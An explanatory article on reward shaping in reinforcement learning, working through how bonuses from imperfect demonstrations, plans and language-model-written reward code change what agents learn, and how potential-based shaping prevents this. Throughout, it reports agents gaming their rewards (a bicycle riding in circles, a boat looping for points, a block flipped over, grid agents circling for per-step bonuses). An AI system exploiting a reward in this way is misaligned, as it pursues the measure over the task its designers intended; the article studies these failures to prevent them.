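# Reward shaping from imperfect demonstrations and language-model plans: how added bonuses change what an agent learns to do

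## Why designers add bonuses, and where the suggestions come from

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Reward shaping adds extra reward so that the agent learns the task sooner. The extra reward usually comes from a hint about how to act, such as a recording of a person doing the task or a plan from a language model. These hints are often wrong in places, and an agent rewarded for following a faulty one may learn to do something other than the task. Whether this happens depends mostly on how the rewards add up.

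### States, returns and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state, and a reward for each such move. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Murphy's book-length overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the standard definitions.

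Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first move, so a reward of 1 on move n contributes γⁿ⁻¹. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. Three quantities then describe how good a policy, or a single action, is:

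- Vπ(s), the value of state s, is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π.
- Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows π from then on.
- Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average action in the same state.

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. There may be several, but they all have the same values, written V* and Q*.

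### Sparse reward and the shaping term

Many tasks reward the agent only at the end, for example once a plug is in its socket. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it is zero on almost every move. Designers like sparse rewards because they are easy to write down, as *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), a study of learning from a handful of demonstrations, points out. However, agents learn slowly from them.

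One cause is that an agent acting at random rarely succeeds. If success takes one particular sequence of ten moves, with four actions available at each, the agent finds it about once in a million attempts. A single success also teaches it little. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state s′. After the first success, only the last move has a non-zero target. The move before it gets one at a later update, and so on back to the start. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly have a related difficulty. They make actions with positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, but Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) observe in *MIRA* that under sparse reward the estimated advantages are near zero or very noisy for most of the early moves.

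*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) shows how poorly an agent can learn when it is rewarded only on success. In the paper's UnlockPickup task, an agent in a small grid world must find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room. A deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) trained without help stayed near zero return throughout. Agents that started from a language model's advice, and sometimes followed it while exploring, approached a return of 0.9 within about half a million steps, even in some runs where one part of the advice was random. The method doesn't change the reward, but the gap in returns is a reason to use hints.

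Shaping puts the hint into the reward. During training the agent receives

r′ = r + F

where r is the true task reward, the one by which the designer will judge the result, and F is the shaping term. F can be very crude. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) it is a constant, 2, which the agent receives for every action that matches a demonstration by an imperfect driving policy. In general F can change which policy is optimal. Murphy's example is a footballing agent that earns extra reward for contact with the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping, which makes F a difference between numbers attached to successive states, avoids this.

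### Sources of suggestions

A suggestion is any hint about how to act that comes from outside the true task reward. The most familiar source is a person. An operator steers the robot, and the recorded states and actions form a reference trajectory, which a program can compare with the agent's behaviour. According to *Fill in the Blanks*, optimal demonstrations are difficult to collect, so many methods use successful but imperfect ones.

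A planner, which needs no operator, takes a description of the available actions, each with preconditions (what must hold beforehand) and effects (what holds afterwards), and searches for a sequence that leads to the goal. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes shaping from plans in STRIPS, the classic format for such descriptions. In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021), the plan is a list of states, and the extra reward depends on the planned state nearest the agent. The reward is larger when that state is later in the list and when the agent is closer to it. Someone still has to write the description of the actions, and any mistake in it carries over into the plan.

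Language models can work from a description in ordinary words. In Nourzad and Joe-Wong's system, a language model supplies subgoals and fragments of trajectories before training. It supplies more during training only after several episodes in which almost nothing the agent did matched the stored material. Kadkol and Wong had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a short program of if-then rules that recommends an action in each situation. They ran the program and sent corrections where it went wrong. The simplest task needed no corrections, and the longest needed about six.

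The agent can also learn from itself through self-imitation, storing the episodes in which it did well and learning to repeat them. *Match or Replay* (2026) reports that this improves exploration and stability under both dense and sparse rewards. Unlike a plan, a past success has already worked at least once in the actual environment. But it may not be a good way to succeed, and *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) identifies the danger as entropy collapse, in which the agent's choices narrow around what worked before and it stops trying anything else.

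### How suggestions go wrong

Detours are the mildest fault in demonstrations. People who operate robots through a laggy video link overshoot, pause and correct themselves, and the recordings include all of it. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained four policies to move a block, each on 100 successful demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 per cent contained pauses and detours. From the 0 per cent set to the 80 per cent set, the demonstrated wrist path grew by 0.215 metres and the policies' own path by 0.194 metres, about 90 per cent as much. The time to finish rose from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds. The experiment covered only one task and one model, and the policies learned by imitation, with no reward for a shorter path, so the 90 per cent figure is best read as how much of a detour a policy copies when nothing discourages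 it.

Software can also produce plans with unnecessary steps. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro puzzles about rearranging towers of labelled blocks. The model found optimal plans for some puzzles with more than 100 goal blocks. But when each tower held two goal blocks whose moves interfered, its valid plans were roughly 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. LAMA, a classical planner that trades plan quality for speed, either failed or returned increasingly wasteful plans once there were about 25 goal blocks.

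Other suggestions leave steps out. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator in virtual reality gave partial demonstrations that never reach the goal. With these demonstrations, one training method converged in none of six runs and another in five of six, so an incomplete suggestion can be useful, depending on how the algorithm uses it. It also matters which step is missing. When Kadkol and Wong replaced the advice for picking up the key with random actions, the advice on its own still earned about 0.88, because an agent acting randomly next to a key soon picks it up. Doing the same to the advice for finding the box cut the figure to about 0.2.

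Loops are a typical fault of rule-based advice. Some of the programs in the same study sent the agent around a closed path through the room, or back and forth between the same few actions. A fixed rule with no memory chooses the same action whenever a situation recurs, so in a predictable world, an agent that follows the rule back to an earlier state will repeat the same loop forever.

A plan can also rest on false assumptions about the environment. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) describes cases in which a language model writes a task description for a planner but omits that an object is inside a closed container, so the plan treats the object as within reach. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checked plans mechanically against hidden formal rules. Depending on the prompting strategy, 46 to 64 per cent of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action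 whose preconditions did not hold, and these plans made up 89 per cent of the failures. The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, which are now old, so the kind of error is more informative than the rate.

Error rates in language-model plans are falling quickly. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where a language model graded complete plans, GPT-4o left out part of the task in 33.5 per cent of its plans and GPT-5 in 2.9 per cent. Violations of explicit constraints fell less steeply, from 43.7 to 16.4 per cent. Both models misread the goal outright in under 2 per cent of plans.

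Wrong subgoals therefore seem to come less from misunderstanding what the user wants than from breaking the task up badly, which includes putting steps in the wrong order. For example, generated rules may have the agent try the door before fetching the key. Kadkol and Wong wrote one deliberately poor set of rules, modelled on faults they had seen in generated ones. Agents that started from it levelled off at a return near 0.1 on UnlockPickup, while agents with correctly ordered advice began at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

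### The two-route example

A task small enough to solve by hand makes the effect of a bonus visible. Two separate routes lead from a start to a goal:

- short route: start → x₁ → x₂ → goal (3 moves)
- long route: start → y₁ → y₂ → y₃ → y₄ → goal (5 moves)

Every move succeeds, and the agent can reverse any move except the one into the goal, which ends the episode. That move gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The suggestion is to take the long route.

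The short route gives the reward on the third move, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81. The long route gives it on the fifth, so its return is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The short route is optimal by 0.1539. This difference comes entirely from discounting, since both routes would return 1 if γ were 1. The same calculation gives the true value of every state.

| State | Fewest moves to the goal | V* |
|---|---|---|
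| start | 3 | 0.81 |
| x₁ | 2 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| y₁ | 4 | 0.729 |
| y₂ | 3 | 0.81 |
| y₃ | 2 | 0.9 |
| y₄ | 1 | 1 |

An agent at y₁ can continue along the long route or turn back and take the short one. Both choices are optimal because each takes four more moves, but an agent that plays optimally from the start never reaches y₁.

The suggestion in this example is flawed only in that it takes a detour. Each step is legal and the route reaches the goal, so it would pass both a formal plan checker and a filter that discards unsuccessful demonstrations. It could easily come from the agent itself. An agent that chooses at random between its two possible moves at each step enters the goal from the long side in three out of eight episodes, and self-imitation might then keep it on that route.

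### Two separate questions

A bonus can change which policy is optimal and how quickly an agent learns. *ELLA* (2021) rewards an agent for completing small subtasks. Its requirements for shaping include leaving the optimal policy unchanged wherever the task is solvable and reducing the experience the agent needs.

The optimal policy depends only on the task and the reward, so in the two-route example we can work it out without running an agent. Learning speed also depends on the algorithm, how the agent explores, and luck. The random agent reaches the goal in 15 moves on average, so a bonus would help little. If both routes were ten times as long, the average would rise to 1,500 moves. A bonus for following the long route could then greatly reduce the searching but still leave the agent on the wrong route.

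Learning speed can also change while the optimal policy stays the same. Kadkol and Wong never altered the reward, so the optimal policy was the same in all their UnlockPickup runs. When they trained the network on the actions in flawed advice, returns fell to nearly zero between half a million and one million steps. With one faulty sub-skill, returns had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by two million steps. When the network instead learned from the same advice only which states were promising, most of these runs reached about 0.9 within half a million steps. A proof that a bonus preserves the optimal policy therefore doesn't show how long an agent will take to find it.

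## How paying for resemblance changes the optimal policy

A raw bonus is a shaping term that pays the agent for matching a suggestion. It may be a fixed amount for every matching step, a larger amount for each subgoal, or the output of a reward program that a language model has written. In all three forms the payments go into the same sum as the true task reward, and the agent maximises the total. (A bonus added to the advantage follows different arithmetic.)

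### A payment for every matching step

Suppose that in the two-route example the agent gets a bonus of b for every move that matches the suggested long route. All five moves count, including the last one into the goal, and the agent gets b again each time it repeats one of them. It gets no bonus for moving backwards or along the short route.

The short route still returns 0.81. The long route returns 0.6561 from the task, plus a bonus of

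b(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) = 4.0951b

It overtakes the short route when 4.0951b exceeds the difference of 0.1539, that is, when b > 0.0376.

The agent also has a way of never finishing. It can step from y₃ to y₄, step back, step forward again, and earn b on every second move. Counted from a forward step, this loop is worth

b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b/(1 − γ²)

or 5.26b at γ = 0.9. An agent at y₄ can enter the goal for 1 + b or step back towards the next payment, which is worth 0.9 × 5.26b = 4.74b because that payment is one move further off. Stepping back is better when 3.74b > 1, that is, when b > 0.268. The best policy is then to walk four steps along the long route and shuttle between y₄ and y₃ for ever.

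The table gives the shaped return of each behaviour, counted from the start, for one value of b in each regime.

| Behaviour | True return | b = 0.02 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.81 | **0.810** | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Long route | 0.6561 | 0.738 | **1.066** | 1.885 |
| Walk to y₄, then shuttle | 0 | 0.131 | 0.655 | **1.964** |

So a bonus worth less than 4 per cent of the goal's reward changes the route. The agent collects the bonus five times, and the total only has to exceed what the short route gains by being quicker, not the goal's full reward of 1.

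The bonus also changes the best action in states off the long route. At x₁, two moves from the goal, turning back to take the long route becomes the better choice once b exceeds 0.084. At x₂, one move from the goal, the threshold is 0.141. With b = 0.15, an agent at x₂ therefore does best to walk back to the start and go the long way, which takes seven moves.

Both thresholds depend heavily on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, they fall to 0.0040 and 0.0205, because discounting then reduces the return from a longer route only slightly and later bonuses keep more of their value. With no discounting, any positive b makes the endless loop optimal.

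This leads to three patterns of bad behaviour. The agent may take a detour, completing the task by a worse route. It may loop, repeating a stretch of behaviour to collect the same bonus again. Or it may avoid finishing, even when it could end the episode successfully, because the bonuses would stop. The shuttling agent both loops and avoids finishing, but either can occur without the other.

### Loops

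The best-known loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent was trained to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent earned reward for driving towards the goal and lost none for driving away, so it could gain reward on every lap of a circle. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

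Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a row of states and no discounting. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so stepping forward and back gives a net reward of 1. An agent that repeats this enough times collects more than any goal reward.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues measured this effect in a small version of the bicycle problem in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. An agent starts in the top-left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and must reach the bottom-right corner. The only true reward is at the goal, and an episode ends there or after 10,000 steps. The agent also received a bonus of 1 for every "right" or "down" action. Averaged over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with this bonus got worse as training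 went on, because it learned to move in a cycle that collected the bonus instead of heading for the goal.

Their numbers fit the two-route calculation. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus of 1 per matching step, the goal reward would have to be at least 49 before the goal was worth entering. The hint was correct, since every shortest path to the goal consists only of moves right and down. An accurate suggestion can therefore produce a loop as easily as a flawed one if the agent can undo a step without penalty and collect the bonus again.

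The same raw bonus did less damage in their other task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent received 0.1 for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Repeating a cycle can be good in this task because the aim is to keep the episode going. But the bonus still changed the optimal policy. Holding the pole exactly upright is perfect for the task but gets no bonus, so a policy that lets the pole rock from side to side scores higher under the shaped reward.

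Loops need not involve movement. Language models that earn a bonus for each step of reasoning can collect it by repeating steps.

### Reluctance to finish, and detours

Murphy describes a footballing agent that might learn to touch the ball over and over, a textbook example of a loop. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) attribute several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to shaping terms that are not differences of potentials.

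*Lucy-SKG* (2023) reports a measured example similar to the football case in Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. The agent's training episodes first grew longer and later shorter. The paper attributes this to the agent first learning to touch the ball, which prolonged the episode and so raised its return, and only afterwards learning that scoring sooner gave the highest return. An agent can therefore delay finishing for a time even when its reward makes finishing the better policy, because touching the ball is easier to learn than scoring. If the rewards for play had outweighed the reward for a goal, more training would have made the delay permanent.

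*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how a boat in a racing game looped endlessly in a harbour for points, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. The points were meant as a stand-in for racing well. No demonstration or plan was involved, but bonuses for resembling one add up in the same way.

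Detours are harder to detect than loops because an agent on a detour still completes the task, whereas a looping agent visibly fails. Most experiments report success rates, which don't distinguish long routes from short ones. In the two-route example, the success rate is 100 per cent on both sides of the 0.0376 threshold. To detect the change, a designer has to measure the true discounted return or the number of moves, and know that a shorter route exists.

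### Paying for subgoals

Designers often reward milestones instead of single steps. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of c for reaching y₂ and no bonus for the other moves of the long route. It reaches y₂ on its second move, so the bonus is worth 0.9c from the start, and the long route beats the short one when 0.9c > 0.1539, or c > 0.171.

If the agent can collect the bonus c every time it arrives at y₂, there is no range of c in which its best policy is to take the detour once and then go to the goal. As soon as c exceeds 0.171, its best policy is to go back and forth over y₂ and never reach the goal. The detour and the loop become worthwhile at the same value of c because the detour and each turn of the loop both delay everything else by two moves and earn one bonus.

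If the agent can collect c only once per episode, the loop disappears, but the detour remains for every c above 0.171. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. A one-time bonus stops the agent from accumulating reward by repetition, but it can still change which trajectory the agent prefers. The reward program also has to keep a record of the bonuses it has already given, which in their system lasts for one episode.

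*Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) gives a player a large reward the first time the ball comes within kicking distance. After that, the player earns reward for kicks and dribbles that bring the ball closer to the opponent's goal and loses reward for sending it towards its own goal, so standing next to the ball and tapping it earns little.

The designer must also choose how to measure a subgoal, and an agent may score well on that measure in ways the designer didn't foresee. In an example from DeepMind (2020), an agent had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. Turning the block upside down on the table also raises that face, so the agent did that instead of picking the block up, which was harder.

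When subgoals come from a language model, some of them may have nothing to do with the task. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) compared plans that Qwen-2.5 14B wrote for 20 grid-world tasks with subgoals chosen by hand. The plans averaged 8 subgoals, of which 5.3 matched none of the hand-chosen ones, and they covered 54.8 per cent of the hand-chosen subgoals. The model is small and old, and a subgoal counted as a match only if it contained at least half of the important words in the hand-chosen one, so some of the 5.3 may be correct steps worded differently. Still, if the agent gets a fixed bonus for each subgoal, it can earn a bonus by taking a detour to any that is truly unnecessary.

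### How much true reward a bonus can cost

There is a general limit on the damage. Suppose the shaping term always lies between 0 and b. The most that any policy can collect in bonuses is then

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

Write V for true value and W for shaped value, which is V plus the expected bonuses. Let π* be a policy that is optimal for the task and μ one that is optimal for the shaped reward. Then, in every state,

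Vπ* ≤ Wπ* ≤ Wμ ≤ Vμ + b/(1 − γ)

The first inequality holds because bonuses are never negative, the second because μ is the best policy for the shaped reward, and the third because the discounted bonuses under μ total at most b/(1 − γ). The agent therefore loses at most b/(1 − γ) of true value by following μ instead of π*.

At γ = 0.9 the limit is 10b. In the two-route example, the short route is therefore guaranteed to remain optimal while 10b < 0.1539, or b < 0.0154. The exact threshold is 0.0376, about two and a half times as high.

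At γ = 0.99, the bound becomes 100b. A bonus of 1 per cent of the goal reward then allows a loss of 1, the entire goal reward, so the bound excludes nothing for bonuses of that size or larger. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 per cent of the goal reward, the designer would have to keep b at or below 0.0001, and so small a bonus may give the agent little help in learning. When the long route becomes optimal at b = 0.0040, the bound allows a loss of 0.40, but the actual loss is 0.0195, about a twentieth of that.

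The bound of b/(1 − γ) can't be improved without knowing more about the task. Consider an agent one move from a goal worth 1 that earns b each time it waits and no bonus for finishing. If b is slightly more than 1 − γ, waiting forever is worth slightly more than 1, so the agent never finishes. It loses the goal's reward of 1, which is just under the bound. The bound looks weak in the two-route example because that task offers only a modest detour at small b, but a designer working on an unfamiliar task doesn't know whether the agent could gain by waiting in the same way.

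Limiting the total gives a stronger guarantee than limiting each payment. If no policy can collect more than B in discounted bonuses over an episode, the same three inequalities show that the loss is at most B, without the factor 1/(1 − γ). The one-time payment at y₂ shows that the loss can equal B. When the route changes at c = 0.171, the agent can collect at most 0.9 × 0.171 = 0.1539, and it loses the same amount.

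Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, applied the principle to simulated football. They evolved programs instead of training agents by reinforcement learning, and scored each team on whole games. The match result counted most, followed by goals in whole points, kicks in hundredths of a point, and getting near the ball in thousandths. Each item outweighed all the lesser ones combined, so once a team had learned to score, the points for kicking had no appreciable influence. The method requires a cap on each item's total for the game. Without one, a hundredth of a point per kick would add up to more than a goal after enough kicks.

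Many designers accept the risk that a bonus will change the optimal policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, an experiment with a running humanoid robot, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct shaping terms, with no guarantee about the optimal policy. An engineer who sees the robot looping to collect a bonus can change the bonus, and in many tasks a modest detour does little harm. These successes are evidence that tuned bonuses can produce useful behaviour, but they don't show whether that behaviour is optimal for the task alone.

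### Reward code written by language models

Language models can also write the whole reward function. Text2Reward gives a language model a goal in plain language and a compact description of the environment, and the model writes a Python program that computes a reward at every step. A person can then watch the trained agent and describe what went wrong, and the model revises the program.

Eureka automates the revision. The model receives the environment's source code and writes several candidate programs. The system trains a policy with each, keeps the best candidates, and returns statistics about their rewards to the model, which writes the next generation. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that neither system divides a task into stages, so the programs become complex and need human feedback or extensive search to get right.

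*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human practitioners on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robotics tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) reports that Text2Reward's rewards did at least as well as hand-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. These comparisons are between dense rewards, so an agent could outperform one trained on the human-written reward on every task and still fall short of the best policy.

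Hounwanou and colleagues point out that neither system restricts its programs to differences of potentials, so neither guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. They add that such rewards do change the optimal policy in practice, and cite Booth and colleagues' 2023 study of trial-and-error reward design. That study, which predates both systems, found that human experts fitted their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. The experts also tended to judge each state and action in isolation, although the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards, which is the same mistake as comparing 0.0376 with 1. A language model that writes rewards line by line may well make this mistake too, but the study did not test that.

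Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, write reward functions for grid-world tasks, and trained agents on each for 3,000 episodes. One function for DoorKey 8×8, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent collected a high total reward by walking in circles and succeeded in only about 5 per cent of episodes.

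This was probably a change in the optimal policy, not just slow learning. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, circling forever with three forward steps for every turn gives a return of about 1.5. Success in these environments gives at most 1, so unless the rest of the reward function added a large reward for finishing, the agent had found a higher-scoring policy than the one its designers wanted.

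The table shows the average percentage success rates over the last 100 training episodes. "Refined" means the model could revise its function up to three times after short trial runs.

| Task | No bonus | First attempt | Refined | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
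| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The model's first attempts helped greatly on DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor, where agents without a bonus rarely succeeded, but hurt performance on the other three tasks. On FourRooms, the hand-written reward did worst of all, so the problem isn't unique to language models. We can't tell from a low success rate alone, after a fixed amount of training, whether a bonus changed the optimal policy or only slowed the search for it, and this remains unknown for LavaGap and FourRooms.

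On DoorKey 8×8, the success rate averaged 58.3% across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points. Almost all of this variation came from differences between the functions the model had written. When Wang and colleagues retrained agents on the same function, the success rate varied by only 0.3 percentage points. Some functions worked and others failed, and more training would not have fixed the ones that failed.

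Some failures had simpler causes, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. When the prompt described the interface completely, the functions passed every check for such errors. A function without them can still reward the wrong thing, so the study also used an automatic warning. If the average shaped reward in a trial run exceeded 0.5 while fewer than 20 per cent of episodes succeeded, the model was told that its function might be rewarding something other than the task.

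It is uncertain how much the warnings themselves contributed. When the model was given only the success rate and the average reward, refinement reached 68.6 per cent success on DoorKey 8×8 and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. A general list of common faults raised these figures to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. Specific warnings raised them to 97.6 and 86.7 per cent, but with ten runs each, the last gain could be chance. In a set of three runs, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 per cent when the researchers switched the warning off, apparently because false alarms had led the model to rewrite functions that were working.

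The feedback in Eureka has a related weakness. *RDA* (2026) observes that it consists only of numbers, so different failures with similar scores look the same to the model. In the two-route example, an agent that shuttles beside the goal and one that has never come near it both have a success rate of zero, but the first needs a smaller bonus and the second may need a larger one. A warning that compares shaped reward with success can separate these two cases, but it is not triggered by the detour. At b = 0.1 the agent takes the long route every time, with a shaped return of 1.07 and a success rate of 100 per cent.

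## How potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy

Potential-based shaping prevents the loops that raw bonuses cause, because an agent that goes back loses what it gained. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher where the state looks more promising. A move from s to s′ then adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the true task reward r. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however badly the designer chooses the potentials. With a condition on the ends of episodes that later work made explicit, the theorem is as follows.

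> Let γ < 1, and let Φ be a bounded function of the state that is zero wherever an episode ends. Then a policy is optimal for the reward r + F if and only if it is optimal for r.

### Why the added terms cancel

Take any episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_T. The discounted sum of its shaping terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Φ(s₁) appears once with the factor +γ and once with −γ. Φ(s₂) appears with +γ² and −γ², and so on. This cancelling is known as telescoping, and it leaves only the two ends:

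γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in s_T, then Φ(s_T) is zero. If the episode never ends, γᵀ approaches zero while Φ stays bounded, so γᵀΦ(s_T) also approaches zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, not on what it did afterwards.

1. Every episode that starts in s has a shaped return of G − Φ(s), where G is its true return.
2. Average over all the episodes that can follow when the agent takes action a in s and then follows π. This gives Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s), where the prime marks the shaped reward. Chance in the environment makes no difference, because step 1 holds for each episode separately.
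3. Average over the actions that π might choose in s. This gives V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s).
4. Every policy's value in s therefore falls by the same amount. A policy with the highest value in every state keeps that position, and no other policy can gain it.

Potential-based shaping also preserves the differences in value between policies. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. For example, a policy that falls 0.01 short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls 0.01 short under the true one. This is useful because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

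A second proof, also in Klassen's slides, starts from the Bellman equation. This equation defines Q* by setting each value equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the reward r + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Only one function solves it, so Q* − Φ is the optimal Q-function for the shaped reward. Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

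The theorem strictly applies to policies that use the whole state, but many agents see only part of it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, extend it to a grid-world agent that sees only the few squares around it. The potentials cancel within each episode whatever the agent can see, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states.

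### The two-route example with a potential

Suppose the designer turns the suggestion to take the long route into potentials of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for y₁ to y₄. The start, the short route and the goal have potential zero. An agent on the long route then receives these shaping terms:

| Move | F | F discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| start → y₁ | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18 | 0.180 |
| y₁ → y₂ | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.144 |
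| y₂ → y₃ | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14 | 0.113 |
| y₃ → y₄ | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.087 |
| y₄ → goal | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.525 |
| Total | | 0 |

The agent gains shaping reward on each of the first four moves and loses all of it on the last. The long route still returns 0.6561 and the short route 0.81, so the short route remains optimal.

The loop between y₃ and y₄ now loses reward. Stepping forward gives 0.12 and stepping back gives 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.26, which is worth −0.234 one move earlier, so each cycle from y₃ loses 0.114. In general, a loop of L moves that starts and ends in s adds (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s). An agent that repeats this loop forever loses 0.114/(1 − 0.81) = 0.6, which is exactly the potential of y₃ and cancels the bonus it gained by walking there. Its shaped return from the starting state is therefore zero, the same as its true return.

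Even the tie at y₁ survives, since both ways to the goal now have a shaped value of 0.529.

When the potential is negative, a loop can earn shaping reward, but no more in total than going straight to the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar, for example, set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. With Φ = −0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent that stands still gets 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.05 on every step. With discounting, this adds up to 0.5 over an endless wait. An agent that finishes at once gets the same 0.5 in one move, because the potential at the goal is 0. Waiting also postpones the goal's own reward.

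### Bounded potentials and a matching discount factor

A potential can be unbounded only if the task has infinitely many states. In an endless corridor where the state n steps along has potential 1/γⁿ, each step forward gives F = γ/γⁿ⁺¹ − 1/γⁿ = 0, so an agent that walks forward forever has a shaping total of zero. An agent that finishes has a total of −Φ(s₀) = −1. Never finishing therefore earns 1 more in shaping than finishing does, which is as much as the goal is worth in the two-route example.

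The γ in F must also match the γ with which the agent discounts its rewards. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) note that in practice "sometimes the discount is skipped", which leaves F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the two-route example, this mistake changes the agent's route. The agent gains 0.2 on each of the long route's first four moves, for a total of 0.688 when discounted to the start. It loses 0.8 on the fifth move, but discounting reduces that loss to 0.525. The long route then returns 0.819, just above the short route's 0.81.

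*PlatoLTL* (2026) trains one agent on many tasks written as logical formulas. Some of the algorithms it can build on discount only the moves that reach certain marked states, but the shaping terms still need ordinary discounting on every move to cancel.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the factor γᵀ can't remove the last potential. In this case, Klassen's version of the theorem requires every policy to eventually reach an end state with zero potential.

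All of this applies to a potential that depends only on the state and stays fixed, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats as the classical case. Potentials that depend on the action or change during training need their own conditions to keep the optimal policy.

### Zero potential where the episode ends

A designer who computes potentials from a formula, such as closeness to the goal, will naturally give end states a potential too. This can change the optimal policy. Suppose the two-route example also has a trap one move from the start, where the episode ends with a true reward of zero. If the trap has potential 1, moving into it gives F = 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. This is more than the 0.81 from the short route, so the agent's best policy is to enter the trap. In an ordinary state, the agent's next move would subtract the potential,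 but the episode ends in the trap, so the agent keeps the bonus. If Φ(trap) = 0, entering the trap gives a return of zero.

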